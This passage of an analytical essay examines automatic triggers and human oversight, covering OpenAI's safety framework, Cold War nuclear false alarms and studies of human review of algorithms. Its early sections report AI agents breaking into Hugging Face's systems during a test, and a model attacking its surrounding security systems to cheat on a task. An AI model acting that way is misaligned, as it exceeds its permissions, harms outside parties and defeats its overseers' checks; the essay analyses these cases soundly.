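So the threshold left managers to decide when the evidence was strong enough for a formal designation, which work had to stop, and what a Critical standard of safeguards would be. The designation came four days after the large run had restarted. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. But it was still rewriting the document in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

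OpenAI based its decision to release Astra on its own tests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, a model with a very hard task could cheat by attacking the security systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI chose the tests and decided what result was good enough.

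A critic had foreseen this difficulty in the 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complaining that the document did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and so "isn't much of a commitment". In November 2026 California sued the company. The state's attorney general accused it of putting growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards.

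OpenAI did pause work, and it says the pauses were expensive, but it is unclear how much the threshold contributed to them. The two-week pause followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI might have stopped some of the same work even if it had never defined a Critical level.

One of the new rules gives staff less discretion. If automated monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. At Knight Capital, by contrast, the program kept trading while staff were in doubt. But Knight was losing money so fast that it could still have lost about $300 million in the 30 minutes this rule allows.

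### Cases that nobody foresaw

The Hugging Face break-in also shows how a trigger can fail to activate in the face of the danger it was meant for. OpenAI had planned to require extra protection during development once a model became Critical. The break-in involved a different unreleased model, when OpenAI had not designated any model as Critical. The company had mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

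A trigger can also fire when it should not. The capital buffer formula would do this in a recession if nobody corrected it, because a fall in GDP distorts the ratio it uses. The Bundesbank could write an exception because it knew about this distortion. If nobody has foreseen a problem, a person has to notice it when it occurs and have permission to act.

Giving someone the power to suspend an automatic trigger brings back some of the delay that the trigger was supposed to remove. A reasonable compromise depends on how long the action takes. The Red Cross can give officials several days to call off a cash programme. A railway that let a controller hold off the brakes after an earthquake warning would lose most of the benefit of automatic braking, so it has to look for unforeseen cases between earthquakes.

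The argument that nobody decides is also strongest here. If the people who set a trigger never imagined the present case, and nobody can stop the action, then no person has decided that it should happen in this case. The institution is responsible for leaving the trigger in place, but it never made a judgement about this case.

### When the model changes and the trigger doesn't

An institution can lose control of a trigger even if every case is familiar. Suppose a town floods when its river reaches 6.8 metres, and its forecasting model always predicts a level 0.3 metres too high. Officials do not know why, but they have learned from experience to order an evacuation when the forecast reaches 7.0 metres, which means the river will actually reach 6.7.

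The vendor then corrects the error. The town still evacuates at a forecast of 7.0 metres, but that forecast now means the river will actually reach 7.0 metres, so a flood that peaks at 6.9 metres no longer triggers an evacuation. The vendor has in effect raised the town's threshold by 0.3 metres without changing the rule, and perhaps without knowing that the rule exists.

An update can also make a trigger fire more often. If a new weather model predicts extreme rain twice as often as the old one, a relief fund that pays out on those predictions may run out of money in half the time.

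Tests of AI models have the same weakness. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen material from the test during training, so it built a new version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. A developer that kept the old test and pass mark could end up acting on a score that partly measured the model's memory of the test.

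With better software to plan its steps and run its code, the same model may also do things it could not do when the developer tested it. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and requires a new assessment after some significant changes to how people can use it.

A town can protect itself more simply by running the old and new models on the same past storms before it accepts an update, and comparing when each would have triggered an evacuation. If the town had done this with the corrected model, it would have seen the alarms for the smaller floods disappear, and could have lowered its evacuation threshold to 6.7 metres. This protection works only if the vendor announces the update before installing it and lets the town refuse it.

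## Human confirmation when there are only minutes

Because nobody can reverse a nuclear launch, most nuclear-armed states say that people will decide whether to use their weapons. But computers do much of the work of detecting an attack, and an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour. Several Cold War false alarms tested what people could do in that time.

### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

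Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south-west of Moscow. His crew monitored Oko, a satellite system that looked for the infrared glow of missile exhaust over American launch sites. The Soviet military had accepted Oko for service only nine months earlier. Oko's computer reported one missile launch, and within minutes it had reported five in total. It gave the warning its highest reliability rating, according to Chatham House, a British research institute.

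Petrov probably could not have kept the warning to himself, although the popular version of the story says he did and so prevented a nuclear war. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds that the alarm went automatically to the command centre of the early-warning army, and apparently on to the General Staff. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which draws on an interview with Petrov, also says the alert reached the General Staff automatically.

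Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the alarm was genuine. His crew tested the equipment and software, found no fault, and then looked for the launches in the satellite pictures. Podvig writes that the pictures did not confirm the launches, while Chatham House says that bad weather prevented a visual check. The difference matters because a picture without missiles would have been evidence against an attack only if it was clear. Petrov reported the alarm as false.

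He had made up his mind in less than five minutes. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only about 15 minutes before impact, so at that point they would have shown nothing even in a real attack. Chatham House nevertheless lists the lack of radar confirmation among his reasons.

His other reasons were better. He expected the United States to start a war with a massive strike, not with five missiles from one base, and he knew that Oko had flaws. Some invented figures show how strong this reasoning can be. Suppose a surprise attack comes on one night in 100,000, and the computer raises a false alarm this serious on one night in 1,000. An alarm then has about a 1 per cent chance of being genuine. If only one real attack in fifty would begin with so few missiles, and every false alarm looks like this one, the chance falls to about one in 5,000.

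Petrov had no such figures and later put the odds at "50/50". Even at those odds, his report was defensible. If he had wrongly dismissed a real attack, the radars would have detected the missiles about ten minutes later, but confirming a false alarm would have given his superiors a reason to prepare for war.

A Soviet commission reportedly found that Oko's software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds above an American missile base in Montana may have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors when the sun, the satellite and the base lined up near the autumn equinox. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch American missile bases from a different angle.

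The Soviet procedure required a person to assess the alarm but did not ensure that this person could assess it well. Petrov was an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and he was on duty only because a colleague was ill. Chatham House suggests that another officer might have examined the data less critically.

The military also gave its officers little reason to contradict the computer. Petrov believed the investigators had tried to blame him for the false alarm. He said in 2004 that if the military had decorated him, others, above all the system's designers, would have had to "take the rap".

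### Validating a warning and ordering a launch

Petrov had the authority to say whether a warning was valid but not to launch anything, and several stages separated his report from a launch order. Podvig reconstructs the Soviet procedure roughly as follows.

| Stage | Who acted | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Oko's computer | Reported launches to higher command centres |
| Validation | Duty officers at the satellite centre, the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff | Judged whether the alarm was genuine |
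| Preliminary command | The Soviet leader, probably with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff | Made it physically possible to transmit a launch order |
| Confirmation | The General Staff | Waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory |
| Launch order | The national leadership | Sent the missiles |

In peacetime the weapons could not carry out a launch order. Even after an explosion, the leaders could choose not to retaliate, for instance if they thought a single missile was an accident. So if Petrov had confirmed the alarm and every officer above him had agreed, Podvig thinks the leaders would at most have issued the preliminary command.

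Chatham House thinks the incident "could very easily" have led to nuclear war. It points out that Soviet leaders feared an American first strike and had their intelligence services looking for signs of one. But it accepts that the Soviet Union probably did not plan to launch on a warning alone, which weakens its case.

Podvig's account seems more convincing, although it relies on memoirs and interviews because hardly any Soviet documents on these incidents are public. It also describes what the leaders were supposed to do, which frightened leaders might not have done. On his website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig says somebody would certainly have recognised the alarm as false. That seems too strong, since he also concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

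Other Soviet incidents suggest that officers often used their own judgement. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert. Officers at all but one recognised the mistake and did not follow the order, while those at the remaining centre put their unit on alert.

In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East demonstrated his computer to a visiting party official by running a training exercise without telling his superiors. The exercise simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

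In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a research rocket from Norway. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice had probably not reached the radar's operators. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his command terminal, known as the "nuclear suitcase", to talk to military leaders. Podvig doubts that he did, partly because some evidence suggests that Yeltsin only saw a demonstration of the terminal after the incident.

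According to Podvig, officers dismissed such alarms because they knew the equipment was unreliable and expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis. Neither reason would help officers much if a reliable system raised a false alarm during a real crisis.

### False alarms in the United States

On 9 November 1979 a test scenario got into the live computer system at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. The system automatically sent a false warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. According to press reports summarised by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, a staff member had loaded an exercise tape by mistake.

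It also quotes the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a former CIA director. Gates writes that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a phone call in the middle of the night reporting an attack. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour.

On 3 June 1980 the computers again showed a missile attack, for a different reason. Bomber crews started their engines. At Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, the crew of an airborne command post taxied into position for take-off. By then the threat had disappeared from the Pentagon's displays, and the senior watch officer told the crew to wait, but a similar aircraft in the Pacific did take off.

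Almost the same false information appeared three days later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, records that officers dealt with it without calling a missile threat conference. Even so, some bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

In March of that year, the Soviet Union had launched real missiles from near the Kuril Islands. This was not unusual, but the area where one of them might land appeared to include Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers held a conference and ended it after five minutes, when they had established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Union.

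A missile from a submarine leaves even less time. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a Pentagon call to William Odom, an aide to Brzezinski, reporting a launch off the Oregon coast. The report was false. Odom said it had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

In all these cases, people could reverse the early responses. Crews could shut down their engines and aircraft could land, so it made sense to begin before anyone was sure. But a rival that notices such preparations may begin its own, which would look like confirmation of the original alarm.

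None of these alarms led to a launch, but it is unclear what a president would have decided if the checks had taken ten minutes longer, or if the alarm had come during a confrontation with Moscow. Carter's defence secretary told him to expect another false alert but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The record supports him, but only for peacetime, when officers had good reason to doubt that anyone was attacking.

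### Launch on warning

Under a policy of launch on warning, a state fires its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before any enemy warhead has landed. The United States keeps this option. Its government usually calls it "launch under attack" and says several independent sensors would have to report the attack. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this name is misleading, because American missiles would leave before anything exploded.

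The Soviet Union considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, and Soviet radars were too close to home to give much warning. The military planned instead to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. According to the assumptions in one Soviet document, about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive and could still destroy 80 targets. From the early 1980s the Soviet Union worked on the ability to launch during an attack, but still only after the first explosions.

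The launch policy affects how much control human approval provides. A leader who can wait for an explosion has evidence that does not come from the warning system, while one who has to launch before impact must rely largely on the system's report. He may have the sole right to give the order, but he has little real control unless he can find out in time whether the report is true.

Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Officers need five minutes to check the alarm, five to reach the president, and five to transmit the order and launch. That leaves the president 15 minutes to decide. If a submarine fires a missile that arrives in ten minutes, he has no time to decide. He can refuse to order a launch in either case, but the policy gives him a reason to order one, because some of his missiles may be destroyed if he waits.

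Other states may be moving towards launch on warning. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use after "reliable data" on a missile launch against Russia. Podvig thinks this may be meant mainly to keep an attacker uncertain. American officials say China is pursuing the same option, and Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of its missile forces, has said China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons land.

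India and Pakistan have even less time. During their conflict in May 2025, an Indian cruise missile hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. In that time a person can do little more than accept or reject what a screen shows.

### Perimeter

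Soviet planners also worried that an attack might kill the leaders before they could order retaliation. Their backup was Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", which could launch special missiles that would send the launch order to the silos, bypassing the command centres in between. Perimeter entered service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which relies on a Wired story that in turn relies on an interview with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer.

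According to Podvig, the leaders' preliminary command would authorise a reserve command post to order a launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leaders and the General Staff's command post were gone. Podvig takes these conditions partly from a book by Yarynich, so his account and the one in Wired are not fully independent.

Sources differ on who or what would then give the order. RAND, an American research organisation, describes an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. Officers in a bunker could fit part of that description, since they would also be acting without the leaders. A stronger claim is that a machine would launch with no person involved.

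Soviet documents show that planners in the 1980s considered a fully automatic mode that they could switch on in a "threatening period", after warning the other side. The same documents show that too few leaders supported it and that the system never operated in this mode. It is not known how much freedom the officers at the reserve post would have had. A Russian news report translated in *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* says that Perimeter has since been modernised, but that alone doesn't establish whether a person is still involved.

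A system like Perimeter could give leaders more time, because they have less reason to launch at the first alarm if they trust it to retaliate after their deaths. But the system could also falsely indicate an attack, which RAND treats as one of three possible routes to an accidental nuclear war. Officers at the post might notice such a mistake, but a fully automatic version would leave nobody to notice it.

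### What governments have promised

Official commitments to human control differ in how much of this process they cover. The 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, while the other main texts are narrower or vaguer.

Section 1638 of the American defence act for fiscal 2025 makes it policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The Biden-Xi statement of 2024 covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". In May 2026 the Trump administration reported that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The Arms Control Association is the source for all three wordings.

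In Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear-armed states to declare that systems using AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons.

| Text | Warning and advice | The decision | Carrying out the order |
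|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Covered if "critical" | Implied | Covered if "critical" |
| Section 1638 | Not covered by this clause | Assumes that the president decides | Covered |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not covered | Covered | Not mentioned |
| United States, May 2026 | Covered | Implied | Covered |
| Resolution 80/23 | Covered as part of the whole system | Covered | Covered as part of the whole system |

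A state could replace every duty officer like Petrov with software that validated alarms and passed them to the president. It would still comply with the Biden-Xi statement and the clause in section 1638, because the president would decide and people would carry out the order. But it would break the 2022 commitment, because validating an alarm is surely critical to informing the decision.

The American wording of May 2026 also covers this case, but it may require less. The 2022 text applies to every critical action. The newer text commits to "a human" in the loop, which a government could claim to satisfy with one officer somewhere in the chain. The resolution's reach depends on what counts as oversight, which it does not define.

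Other governments have used broader phrases. Britain promises "human political control" of its weapons at all times, and India says it will keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control. Russia reported in 2026 that human judgement plays a "decisive role". It has also opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that the term has no clear legal definition. In these statements, none of the three governments says whether a person has to check a warning before it reaches the leaders.

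The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). The resolution is not legally binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

| Vote | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|
| Against | United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea |
| Abstained | China, India, Pakistan |

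The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not mention the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command systems, and China gave similar reasons. Russia said that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out some risks and ignored differences in how states run their systems. The votes therefore suggest that governments are more willing to announce human control in their own words than to let other states define it. They do not show that these governments want machines to decide.

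Some have also dropped the promise from other texts. Kimball (2026) points out in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the 2023 first draft of an American-led declaration on military AI included the words on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but the published version omits them. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for nuclear disarmament.

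### Would AI give leaders more time?

The best argument for AI in early warning is that a better detector, like a better flood model, could reduce both false alarms and misses. Su and colleagues accept that AI could sift large amounts of sensor data faster and spot an attack sooner, which might give leaders more time. A system trained on years of sensor data showing sunlight reflected off clouds might not have raised the 1983 alarm.

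The head of US nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "integral" to their mission because they help interpret large streams of data. This does not mean AI validates missile warnings, and Su and colleagues find no direct link yet between AI and recent efforts to build launch-on-warning capabilities.

Lack of data limits how far anyone can test such a system. A town can compare its flood model with past floods, but no country has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have to rely on tests, exercises and simulations to find out whether the system would recognise one. They can use real data to measure how often it mistakes clouds, rockets or meteors for missiles, but data from ordinary nights may not include a rare event like the alignment of 1983.

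A more accurate system could make the remaining false alarms more dangerous. Soviet officers doubted their equipment because it failed so often. If a system gives a false alarm only once in twenty years, the officer on duty may never have seen one and has less reason to doubt the alarm. Kimball warns of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, as do Su and colleagues.

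AI could also leave officers unable to check a warning. Petrov's crew could compare the computer's warning with a separate picture. Software that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data into one estimate may be more accurate on average, but an officer who sees only that estimate has nothing to compare it with. Kimball cites a warning by Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, that such combined estimates may create "false confidence".

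Faster analysis can give leaders more time to decide, depending on how they use the minutes it saves. If AI cuts the time for checking an alarm from five minutes to one, the president can have four more minutes to think. The military could instead use those minutes to promise a faster launch, especially if it believes a rival has done so. Su and colleagues think states may adopt launch on warning because AI helps their rivals find submarines and mobile missiles. AI would then shorten the time for a decision even in a country that kept AI out of its own warning system.

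Automated advice may also narrow the options a president considers. Kimball describes proposals for algorithms to list possible strikes during an attack. With only minutes left, a president is unlikely to think of an option that is not on the list, such as waiting or telephoning the other side. A promise of human control over the decision would not prevent this narrowing, because the president would still give the order.

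Language models add the risk that the advice favours escalation. According to Su and colleagues, several studies and war games have found that such models can contribute to escalation or nuclear use. The experiment they cite, by Rivera and colleagues, dates from 2024 and tested models much weaker than today's. It also tested the models' own choices, so it cannot show what a president would do with their advice.

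Kimball wants states to keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch systems and to bar AI from choosing nuclear targets. Disconnecting the systems would stop a machine from launching weapons by itself, but it would not stop a president who believes a false alarm from ordering a launch.

Kimball also asks states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, and the Soviet case somewhat supports this. Podvig considers the decision not to rely on launch on warning perhaps the most important protection against a mistaken war. Petrov's report helped his superiors reach the right answer that night, but their prescribed procedure also allowed them to wait and see whether anything exploded.

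## What human reviewers do with automated recommendations

Petrov judged one alarm, so his case cannot show how often officers like him would have been right. Judges, caseworkers and job-centre clerks check automated recommendations every working day, and researchers can compare thousands of their decisions with what the system advised. These comparisons test whether human reviewers protect people from the system's mistakes, as many institutions assume.

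### The argument for review

The argument for human review assumes that reviewers can detect the system's errors, will look for them, are free to depart from the recommendation, and improve outcomes when they do. If any of these assumptions is false, an institution can require a reviewer's signature on every decision and still let the errors through.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a reviewer must meet to reduce a system's risks. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and see how to avert it. Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which an exhausted or bored reviewer may lack. A reviewer with fitting intentions wants to do the job properly.

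| Premise | Condition it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can detect errors | Epistemic access | The reviewer sees a score but not the records behind it |
| They look for errors | Self-control and fitting intentions | The reviewer is tired, or wants only to clear the queue |
| They are free to depart | Causal power | Managers ignore or reverse every override |
| Outcomes improve when they depart | All four, but especially epistemic access | The reviewer rejects the wrong recommendations |

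A reviewer who is alert, well-meaning and free to reject recommendations can still make decisions worse. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. If a reviewer corrects 60 of the errors but also rejects 90 of the 900 correct recommendations, the number of errors rises from 100 to 130.

The same arithmetic makes most flood alarms false when floods are rare. The reviewer's results also get worse as the system improves. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and she is as perceptive as before, she corrects 12 of them but wrongly overrides 98 that were right. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a reviewer who mainly prevents very harmful ones could still be worth having.

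### Too few overrides

In 2014 Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A program calculated each person's profile from their answers to a set of questions, and clerks could change it. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, clerks changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. Clerks would also make few changes if the system were accurate, but their reasons for leaving profiles unchanged included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective, which would apply equally when a profile was wrong. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after the constitutional court objected to its legal basis.

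American immigration officers kept following their software when its recommendations changed. The program advised them whether to detain or release people, and in June 2017 it stopped recommending release. It then recommended detention much more often, but officers were only slightly more likely to override that recommendation than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. The officials who controlled the program could therefore change what happened to detainees even though the same officers still signed the decisions.

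Psychologists distinguish two errors caused by automation bias. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no alert, and a commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid. The students' instruments were always accurate. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to mention, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about 65 per cent of the time.

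Language models can have a similar effect on experts. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues reported a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had training in AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, and the others about 85. The trial was small and used invented cases, and current models make fewer mistakes than the one in the trial.

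### Frequent overrides that do harm

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States often overrode their software's recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges there between 2016 and 2020. Before each hearing, the judge received a report with two risk scores, one for missing court and one for being arrested again, and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also included information the scores left out, such as details of the charge and notes from a pretrial officer. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain.

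A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends will probably see more misconduct, even if she assesses every defendant correctly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. This method takes her tolerance for risk as given and tests only whether she picked the right people to release.

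Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80 per cent see misconduct in 12 per cent of those they release, and judges who release 90 per cent see it in 13 per cent. Extending that trend suggests a rate of 14 per cent if judges released everyone below that score. Angelova and colleagues made such estimates at many scores.

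The study found that judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Around 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The more accurate judges had similar politics and experience to the rest, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used, so a court that only counted overrides could not have told the two groups apart. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm did not use. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

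The less accurate judges also became stricter with the unrelated defendants who came next after they heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release. Their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

These judges usually decided from the written report before speaking to anyone, and most hearings lasted less than five minutes, so the study is strong evidence about quick overrides but weaker on what a judge could do with a proper hearing. It also measures judges against a narrow legal goal. At sentencing, where a judge may weigh punishment and mercy as well as risk, overriding a recommendation would not necessarily be a mistake even if it raised the rate of reoffending.

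Results from other courts are less discouraging, but they don't show that judges reliably catch errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges followed another risk tool 70 per cent of the time. These judges' error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool.

Overrides can also be unfair. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) recounts that Kentucky introduced a risk tool partly to reduce pretrial detention, but judges overrode its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The tool widened the racial gap in releases and did not increase releases overall.

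One possible cause is selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice that fits what one already believes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands in experiments published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance and decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew. In a sample of 904 people, they followed a negative prediction more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert, so selective adherence may be a problem with advice in general.

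Selective adherence did not appear among 1,345 Dutch civil servants. The experiment took place soon after a scandal in which the tax authority, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, selective adherence is not inevitable, but one experiment cannot show how long that alertness lasts.

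### Overrides that help

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault created something close to an experiment on whether reviewers notice errors. Since 2016 the county has used a program to help staff decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. The program estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). In the first version, staff saw a score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk of removal was high enough, the program labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

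For some time the program miscalculated some of its inputs, often recording a zero where the county's records held a real value. Using data on 11,802 reports, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff had seen.

Staff investigated 66 per cent of the cases that the program labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those that had the label only because of the fault. They did better with scores that were too low. When the program showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of the families whose real score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the others. More than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low later received services, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

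So the staff noticed many dangerous cases whose risk the program had understated, but still investigated most of the families it had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation. They corrected individual decisions but don't seem to have realised that the program was faulty, and it continued to produce wrong scores.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff succeeded because they heard the original call, could open the county's records and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The last reason is worrying for the long run, because people who start after a program arrives may never learn that skill. The researchers could not test these explanations, since they only had records of what had already happened.

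Reviewers have also reduced some unfair effects by departing from automated recommendations. According to a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues, Allegheny's program alone would have selected Black children for investigation at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children, while the staff's actual decisions produced a gap of 9 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) compare the county's decisions with and without the program and find that introducing it reduced racial disparities. These results are compatible, since staff using the program may have produced smaller disparities than either staff or the program would have alone.

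In Virginia, a sentencing tool would have led to longer sentences for young people if judges had followed it. *Ghosting the Machine* notes that judges systematically departed from the tool's advice, which prevented some of this harm but also gave up some of the tool's potential benefits. The same judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score. Taking away the judges' discretion would have prevented that harm to Black defendants, but it would also have removed the protection for young people.

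### Helping people and checking machines

The evidence looks contradictory partly because some studies measure whether people decide better with a system's advice than without it, while others measure whether the system does better with human reviewers than without them. The first comparison is useful to an office deciding whether to give its staff such advice. The case for requiring human review depends on the second.

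In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to people alone and to AI alone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Tasks that involved choosing between options tended to show losses, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains.

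People who are good at a task may also be good at knowing when to trust advice about it, which would explain the pattern. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most used short tasks with little at stake. They don't show how a doctor or a judge works with today's models, but they give little reason to assume that a weaker reviewer will improve a stronger system.

Field trials give better evidence that advice can help staff. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 4,681 reports to an American child-protection agency. The workers who chose which cases to investigate could see a risk score for some of the families. A program calculated the score from records the workers could already read, and they did not have to consult or follow it. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 29 per cent lower among families whose scores were available to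 workers than among the other families.

An earlier summary of the trial reported that, with the score available, workers became less likely to investigate families it rated high-risk and more likely to investigate those it rated low-risk. *Better Together?* reports that workers examined complementary information more carefully, which may explain how the score could help people who often did not follow it. If so, a manager who told workers to follow the score could have removed part of its benefit.

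Supervisors in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, responded more directly to risk scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes a randomised evaluation of 4,752 children's cases over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score arranged foster care or services for more of the highest-risk children and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that the score widened racial gaps. Neither trial tested what would have happened if the program had decided alone.

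A language model can also check a person's decision after they have made it. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tried this with OpenAI in 2025 in a study of almost 40,000 visits. In about half of them, the model read the clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes, and the clinicians decided whether to change anything. Because they had already formed a judgement, they had something to compare the model's advice with. In a sample that other doctors assessed, clinicians with the model made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. However, patients did not report significantly better health. OpenAI also helped to run the study.

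### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green objects that nearly all these policies assume people can review automated recommendations, while most of the evidence suggests that they cannot do so reliably.

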